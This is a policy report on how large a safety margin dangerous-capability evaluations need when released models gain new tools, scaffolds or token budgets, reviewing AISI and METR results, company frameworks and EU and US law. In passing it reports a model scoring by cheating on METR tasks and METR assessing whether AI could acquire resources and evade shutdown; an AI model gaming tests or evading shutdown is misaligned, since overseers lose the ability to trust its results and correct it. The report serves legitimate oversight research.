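One part of the margin covers the elicitation gap, the difference between what the test shows and what the model could do that same day with better prompts, tools, scaffolds or fine-tuning. The other covers growth in tools until the next evaluation. For a time horizon, the two parts multiply:

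horizon to plan for = H₀ × E × 2^(t/D)

H₀ is the measured horizon, E is the elicitation factor, t is the time until the developer can act on a new test, and D is the time better tools alone would take to double the horizon.

For example, if the measured horizon is 4 hours, the elicitation factor is 1.5 and the tool-only doubling time is 12 months, the developer should plan for a horizon of about 8.5 hours after six months and 48 hours after three years. The table shows results under different assumptions.

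| Elicitation factor | Tool-only doubling time | After six months | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | no growth | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| 1.5 | 24 months | 7.1 hours | 17 hours |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 hours | 48 hours |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 12 hours | 384 hours |
| 7 | 12 months | 40 hours | 224 hours |

The elicitation factor affects the margin most over six months, but the doubling time matters most over three years. Plausible doubling times give three-year margins that differ by a factor of more than twenty.

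### How large is the gap on the test day?

The factor of 7 in the table comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports how far models get on hacking tasks with different token budgets. For current frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The scores at the smaller budget therefore greatly understated what the models could already do.

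A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because the number of tokens an agent needs grows with the time a person would take. One simulated network attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested could finish it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An attacker could easily afford such budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that a run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds. That would use up nearly all the buffer in Anthropic's 10% rule. Falling prices have the same effect as new tools, since a budget that is too expensive for most users at the time of the test may be cheap a year later.

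The factor of 7 doesn't apply everywhere. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI suspects that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. Scaffolds may also matter less than they did. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that the best outside scaffold raised average success on SWE-bench by almost 40% in late 2024, but that the gap has since narrowed. AISI can't tell whether scaffolds have become less useful, the benchmark is nearly exhausted, or scaffold builders have yet to catch up with newer models.

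The right margin also depends on who might misuse the model. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious actors differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. The margin can be much smaller for an amateur with a chat window than for a well-funded team that can fine-tune the model.

### How fast do tools improve a fixed model?

There is much less evidence for the tool-only doubling time. Davidson and colleagues leave the rate of improvement from enhancements as a question for future work, and note that an answer would help in designing buffers. The gain from METR's year of scaffold work on GPT-4 would correspond to a doubling time of about 14 months if success fell with task length as it does for Claude Opus 4.6, but the gain was not statistically significant. The 35 releases of Qwen Code also showed no significant improvement.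 By contrast, the SWE-bench submissions that paired one scaffold with Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained the equivalent of more than two doublings, though a change of model may explain some of that.

Assuming steady doubling for three years is probably too pessimistic for most tasks, because the model's own abilities stay fixed and a scaffold can correct a given weakness only once. If tools stopped helping after 18 months, the illustrative model would level off at 17 hours instead of reaching 48. An old model could still take part in much longer tasks by calling a newer model as a tool, but most of the new danger would then come from the newer model, whose evaluation should cover it.

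### Hosted and open models

The period t differs greatly between hosted and open models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can test it again in six months and restrict it if the result is bad. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the developer's options: monitoring use, updating safeguards, controlling access and withdrawing the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses these options permanently, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it in private.

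A single test of an open model therefore has to cover the model's whole useful life. Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of 40 hours. Under the central assumptions in the table, the limit for a hosted model is a measured horizon of 19 hours if the developer can retest and act within six months. The limit for an open model that people will use for three years is only 3.3 hours. The example model, which measures 4 hours, would pass as a hosted service but fail as an open release.

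Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use the model as if it were open. A developer with weak security therefore needs a margin closer to the three-year one, even if it never intends to publish the weights. The elicitation factor should also be larger, because anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model without a hosted service's limits.

### A six-month extrapolation in practice

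METR used a forecast as its margin in November 2025, when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then estimated how far OpenAI's models might advance in the next six months:

1. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating both the model's horizon and the growth rate of OpenAI's models.
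2. It started the growth 60 days early, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally.
3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections.

This calculation gave a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, about five times the measured one. METR expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay below 20 hours. It judged even a 20-hour horizon too short for an AI to speed up AI research more than tenfold or to acquire resources and evade shutdown, the two dangers it was assessing. It treated benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real performance, because agents usually do worse in messier settings.

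The extrapolation did not cover misuse, chemical or biological weapons, or persuasion, and it assumed no sudden break in the trend. It was also about OpenAI's next models rather than new tools for this one. Models have been improving faster than tools alone seem to improve them, so a fivefold margin is generous for six months of new tools. In the illustrative case above, that margin would last about 21 months, but it would not cover a test-day factor of 7.

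METR looked for a gap on the test day. OpenAI's Codex scaffold gave a horizon below an hour, worse than METR's own scaffold, and allowing more than 5 million tokens per attempt helped only modestly. OpenAI said it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically, but METR did not verify this. Scoring decisions made more difference. When METR removed seven faulty tasks and counted successes the model achieved by cheating, the horizon rose by a factor of 1.9 to about 5 hours 15 minutes. This factor is larger than the elicitation factor in the example.

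Later results fit the forecast for OpenAI but not for the whole industry. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, had a horizon of 5.8 hours, well within the projection. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours that month, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. A margin based on OpenAI's trend would have been too small for Anthropic's models.

### The costs of being wrong

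If the margin is too small, a developer may release a model that later tools make dangerous. If it is too large, people lose the use of a model because of abilities it may never show. AISI lists private hosting, adaptation to special tasks, low cost and some kinds of safety research among the benefits of open models.

Let M be the loss from missing a real danger and R the loss from a needless restriction. Restricting the model is the better choice when the probability of danger exceeds R/(R + M). If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless restriction, the developer should restrict the model when that probability is above 1%. If a miss is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 10%.

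In the example with a dangerous level of 40 hours, suppose the six-month estimate of 8.5 hours has a standard error of one doubling. The chance of exceeding 40 hours is then about 1.3%, so the two ratios for weighing the errors lead to opposite decisions. After three years, the chance is more than half, and both ratios lead to restriction. People who agree on every measurement can therefore disagree about the margin if they weigh the two errors differently.

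Newer models weaken the case for a three-year margin. Even at the seven-month doubling time in METR's original time-horizon paper, the time horizon of leading models would grow from 4 hours to about 140 in three years, far beyond the old model's 48. AISI estimates that recent open models trail closed ones by only 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks. If another developer will soon publish an equally capable model, holding back the old one mainly gives defenders more time. That time is still valuable, and the argument fails if other developers also hold back their models.

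A wide margin is also less burdensome if crossing it leads to more testing instead of a ban. METR recommends more testing as the usual first response because its protocol gives only an early warning. METR also warns that a developer under pressure might design the new test to produce the result it wants, and calls for independent experts to examine it.

### Fixed margins, forecasts and retesting

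A fixed margin, such as the 10% rule, is easy to state in advance and hard for a developer to adjust afterwards in its own favor. But it doesn't account for how long the model will be in use. It can be too large for a hosted model on routine coding tasks, where scaffolds now add little, and too small for an open model that can use long token budgets.

Forecasts can be adjusted for the period they cover, but their accuracy over several years depends on a doubling time that researchers have hardly measured. They are also poor at predicting sudden changes, such as a new payment service that lets agents complete a previously impossible fraud.

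Retesting replaces most of the forecast with a measurement. If a test takes a month and the developer runs one every three months, the margin has to cover four months of tool growth. The illustrative horizon to plan for then falls from 8.5 hours to about 7.6. That is a small reduction for four evaluations a year, since METR designed its protocol for a budget of a few million dollars and about a month's work. If the doubling time were six months instead of twelve, the reduction would be larger, from 12 hours to 9.5.

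Monitoring can show when an early retest is worth the money. A hosted model receives descriptions of its tools as part of its input, so the developer can see when users start connecting a new kind of tool. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers analyse inputs and outputs and block risky enhancements, so that they need a smaller buffer. This doesn't work for stolen or published weights, whose users can build tools in private. Public tool registries would still give some warning, but no one could withdraw the model.

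A developer with limited resources for evaluating a hosted model therefore does best to test it thoroughly with large token budgets, leave a margin of a few months, and retest it whenever an important new tool appears. For an open model, the developer has to set the full margin before release. The developer can reduce the uncertainty by testing the model with simulated versions of tools that don't exist yet and by fine-tuning it as an attacker would.

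## What do company frameworks and laws require when a released model gains tools?

A developer that retests a released model because an important new tool has appeared usually does so by choice. Most company frameworks and laws impose duties when a developer releases a new model, and only a few provisions cover a released model that gains new tools.

### What developers have promised

Leading developers publish frameworks that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches one. The main examples are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which the company revised twice in 2025.

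| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer assesses | Models, against thresholds worded for "AI systems" | Models and major agentic systems | Models, with scaffolds that users are likely to build |
| Tools for testers | Not specified | Best scaffolds available | "Appropriate" scaffolds |
| When it reassesses | Every 3 to 6 months, and for a significantly more capable model | For new models and major changes in deployment | Regularly, and after unusual jumps in capability |
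| Margin | Not specified | No number, but test results count as a lower bound | An alert level below the dangerous one, with no number |

Anthropic regularly assesses all its public models and its riskiest internal ones in Risk Reports. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. Giving an existing public model a new tool doesn't trigger this requirement, because Anthropic isn't releasing a model. The rule for internal models is broader, requiring Anthropic to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than those it has already analysed. A new tool could lead it to that conclusion.

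A Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If a public model gains a tool the day after that date, and the next report comes out six months after the last, about seven months may pass before a report covers the tool.

Earlier versions of the policy had numerical triggers for reassessment. From October 2024, Anthropic reassessed its models after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated post-training enhancements, which include better tools and scaffolds. The original policy set that interval at three months and also required a buffer equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute. Anthropic dropped the buffer in 2024 and both triggers when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

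OpenAI's framework deals with tools more directly. Its testers try to match what a capable attacker could get out of the model with the best scaffolds available at the time. A significant new feature requires a new assessment if it makes the existing report inaccurate. Two of the thresholds in OpenAI's highest category, Critical, describe models with tools. A model reaches the biological threshold if it "can be connected to tools and equipment" to make a regulated or novel biological threat without human help. The words "can be connected" mean OpenAI has to consider equipment that nobody has attached yet. The cybersecurity threshold refers to a "tool-augmented model" that finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems.

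OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used to have numerical triggers for new tests, but both have dropped them. OpenAI's beta framework from December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

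Anthropic said it changed its own retesting rule because the three-month interval led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, and because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. That is a fair reason to avoid false precision, given how little evidence there is on the growth of tools. But it leaves outsiders with no number to check, so they can't easily tell when a retest is overdue. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about safeguards, arguing that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

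### How European law treats added tools

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and for systems.

Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and must consider the model's autonomy and access to tools, among other criteria, when deciding.

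The EU AI Act's rules for AI systems depend mainly on what a system is for. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and safety components of critical infrastructure. Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the legal duties of its provider. A modification is substantial if the original assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's purpose. Connecting a new tool can meet that definition even if the model is not retrained. A company also takes on a provider's duties if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

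The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set a much higher threshold for modified models. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. Its duties then cover only the modification. Adding tools without further training does not count toward this threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closest to requiring a retest for new tools. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter covers models with systemic risk, and its answers to the four questions are more specific than those of most company frameworks:

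- Signatories assess the model, but they take account of the systems that people build with it.
- Testers must match the skill of likely attackers and the scaffolds and tools that users are expected to have.
- Signatories must update their report on a model if they have reason to think its risks are no longer acceptable on the original grounds. The examples include access to additional tools, more inference compute and new integrations. For their most capable models, they generally update the report at least every six months.
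- Signatories must leave a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. The Code doesn't give a size for it.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for the developer's later fine-tuning and other material modifications. A developer must publish a report about each new frontier model, or "substantially modified" version of an existing one, before or when it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include an assessment of catastrophic risk.

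The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in a published framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. One developer could count a new set of laboratory tools as a substantial modification, while another might count only further training. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the state could learn about new internal tools that way.

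New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach, but developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days. Incident reports can show that a tool has made a model dangerous, but only after something has gone wrong.

### Why compute thresholds miss tools

Training compute is a convenient legal threshold because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and the few companies above the threshold are easy to identify. But it measures only one source of capability. Writing a scaffold or connecting a service uses no training compute, and compute spent running the finished system doesn't count toward the threshold.

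Even teaching a model to use tools can take far less compute than the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines. Toolformer would have needed about 500 times as much compute for that step to reach the threshold.

The EU AI Act applies its presumption of high-impact capabilities to each model separately, so a system that combines models can exceed 10²⁵ training operations in total without triggering it. For example, if two models were each trained with 6 × 10²⁴ operations and one calls the other as a tool, the pair used 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, but each model is below the threshold.

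Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that the thresholds serve only to pick out which developers to examine. If a model is already above the threshold, its developer keeps the same duties when the model gains tools, so it matters less that the threshold doesn't count the added capability. This omission matters most for models just below the threshold and for companies that build on other developers' models, because capability gains alone, however large, don't bring them under the rules.

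### A company connects a model to laboratory equipment

Suppose a biotechnology company uses a released model through its developer's paid service. Without retraining the model, the company connects it to a DNA-ordering account and a liquid-handling robot. The model could already suggest experiments, and the system can now carry them out.

| Rules | What the company must do | What the model's developer must do |
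|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policies | Follow the Usage Policy | Cover the model in the next Risk Report |
| OpenAI's framework | Nothing under the framework itself | Judge before release what the model could do with such equipment |
| EU AI Act and Code | Assess the system if its use is high-risk | Evaluate the model, and update the report if new tools or integrations undermine it |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing, unless it trains frontier models itself | Report on new and substantially modified models |

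Anthropic's terms of service govern how the company uses its model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), effective November 12, applies to businesses that build on its models and to their customers. It includes guidelines for agents and for software in Anthropic's directories, and Anthropic may limit or end a violator's access. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) adds controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously, which would include running the robot. The law firm Marks & Clerk, in *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), warns that Anthropic may also sanction a company for what its users do. These terms let Anthropic stop a dangerous use, but they govern conduct and don't replace a test of what the combined system can do.

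Under the EU AI Act, the company is not the provider of a new model, because it did no training. It may be the provider of an AI system, but laboratory automation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Machinery rules could still cover the robot if the AI performs a safety function. If the company built the system solely for scientific research and development, the Act may not apply to it.

The main duty therefore falls on the model's developer, mostly before release. The developer has to anticipate that someone will connect the model to a robot. After release, the European Code requires an update only if the developer has reason to believe that the new connection changes the risk. A developer that hosts its model can watch for such connections, but the developer of an open model may never find out about them.

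A security company could connect a released OpenAI model to software that scans networks and tests known attacks. OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold covers what the model could do with such tools, so OpenAI should have considered them in advance. The company would have to assess the resulting product under the EU's high-risk rules if it sold it as a safety component for a power grid, but probably not if it sold it for testing office networks.

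Neither company would usually have to test the finished system for dangerous capabilities before switching it on, although each knows exactly which tools it has connected.

### Promises, legal duties and enforcement

The AI Act and SB 53 are binding. The European duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 since January 2026. Both powers are so recent that enforcement has not yet settled how much a new tool must change a model before its developer has to reassess it. The Commission's guidelines explain how it intends to apply the Act, but courts ultimately decide what the Act means. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers that don't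 sign must comply with the Act another way.

SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the state can penalise them for failing to follow it. This gives companies a reason to keep their legal framework separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* leaves the requirements of SB 53 to separate documents. OpenAI likewise has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with sections on model reporting and safety incidents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's compliance framework is weaker than its main policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. The post also criticises a draft federal bill from Anthropic that would override significant parts of state law.

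Companies can also change their voluntary commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Its 2026 policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and doesn't promise that Anthropic will meet the industry-wide standard alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers this more honest than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow in practice, but worries that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken theirs. GovAI also notes that the new reports still rely largely on self-reporting.

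In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed some of its own requirements. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques such as chain of thought, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk minimal, then lengthened the interval between evaluations and removed the buffer. It deserves credit for the disclosure, but Anthropic itself found the breach, judged its seriousness and rewrote the rule.

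Outside reviewers can dispute such judgements but can't overrule them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on non-public data from Anthropic. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in use on July 15 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold.

OpenAI has shown that a company may also apply its framework against its own commercial interest. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability for Astra, a model it had not yet released. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development. However, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* notes that OpenAI's management makes the final decision on safeguards, and that the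 company may reopen an assessment in light of new data but does not have to.

### Should rules apply to models, systems or uses?

Rules for models reach many products through a few developers. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and testing. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has proposed a law based on this view. Developers would have to assess risks before training or internally deploying a new frontier model, and regulators could block a release, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Relying on such rules alone is a problem because a developer cannot foresee every tool. The biotechnology company's robot, for example, would arrive after all of those checks.

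If the law regulated systems instead, the company that connects the robot would have to test the combination. It knows which tools the model has and what they are permitted to do, so it can run a more realistic test than the developer could. But there are far too many systems for each to have a full safety evaluation, and most companies have no experts in biological weapons or cyberattacks. An agent that finds new tools while it works also has no fixed set to test. A narrower rule could require an assessment only before someone connects a model to listed equipment, such as DNA synthesisers. That would cover the biotechnology company at a manageable cost, although a regulator would have to keep the list up to date and a malicious user would ignore the rule.

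Rules about use punish harmful acts, whichever model or tool made them possible, without restricting harmless products. They also don't go out of date when a new scaffold appears. But a penalty after a pandemic or a major attack cannot undo the damage, and penalties are least likely to deter the people most likely to cause such disasters. Use rules can work before the harm occurs when a developer or an equipment supplier can watch for violations and cut off access, as Anthropic's terms allow, but this protection is much weaker for an open model.
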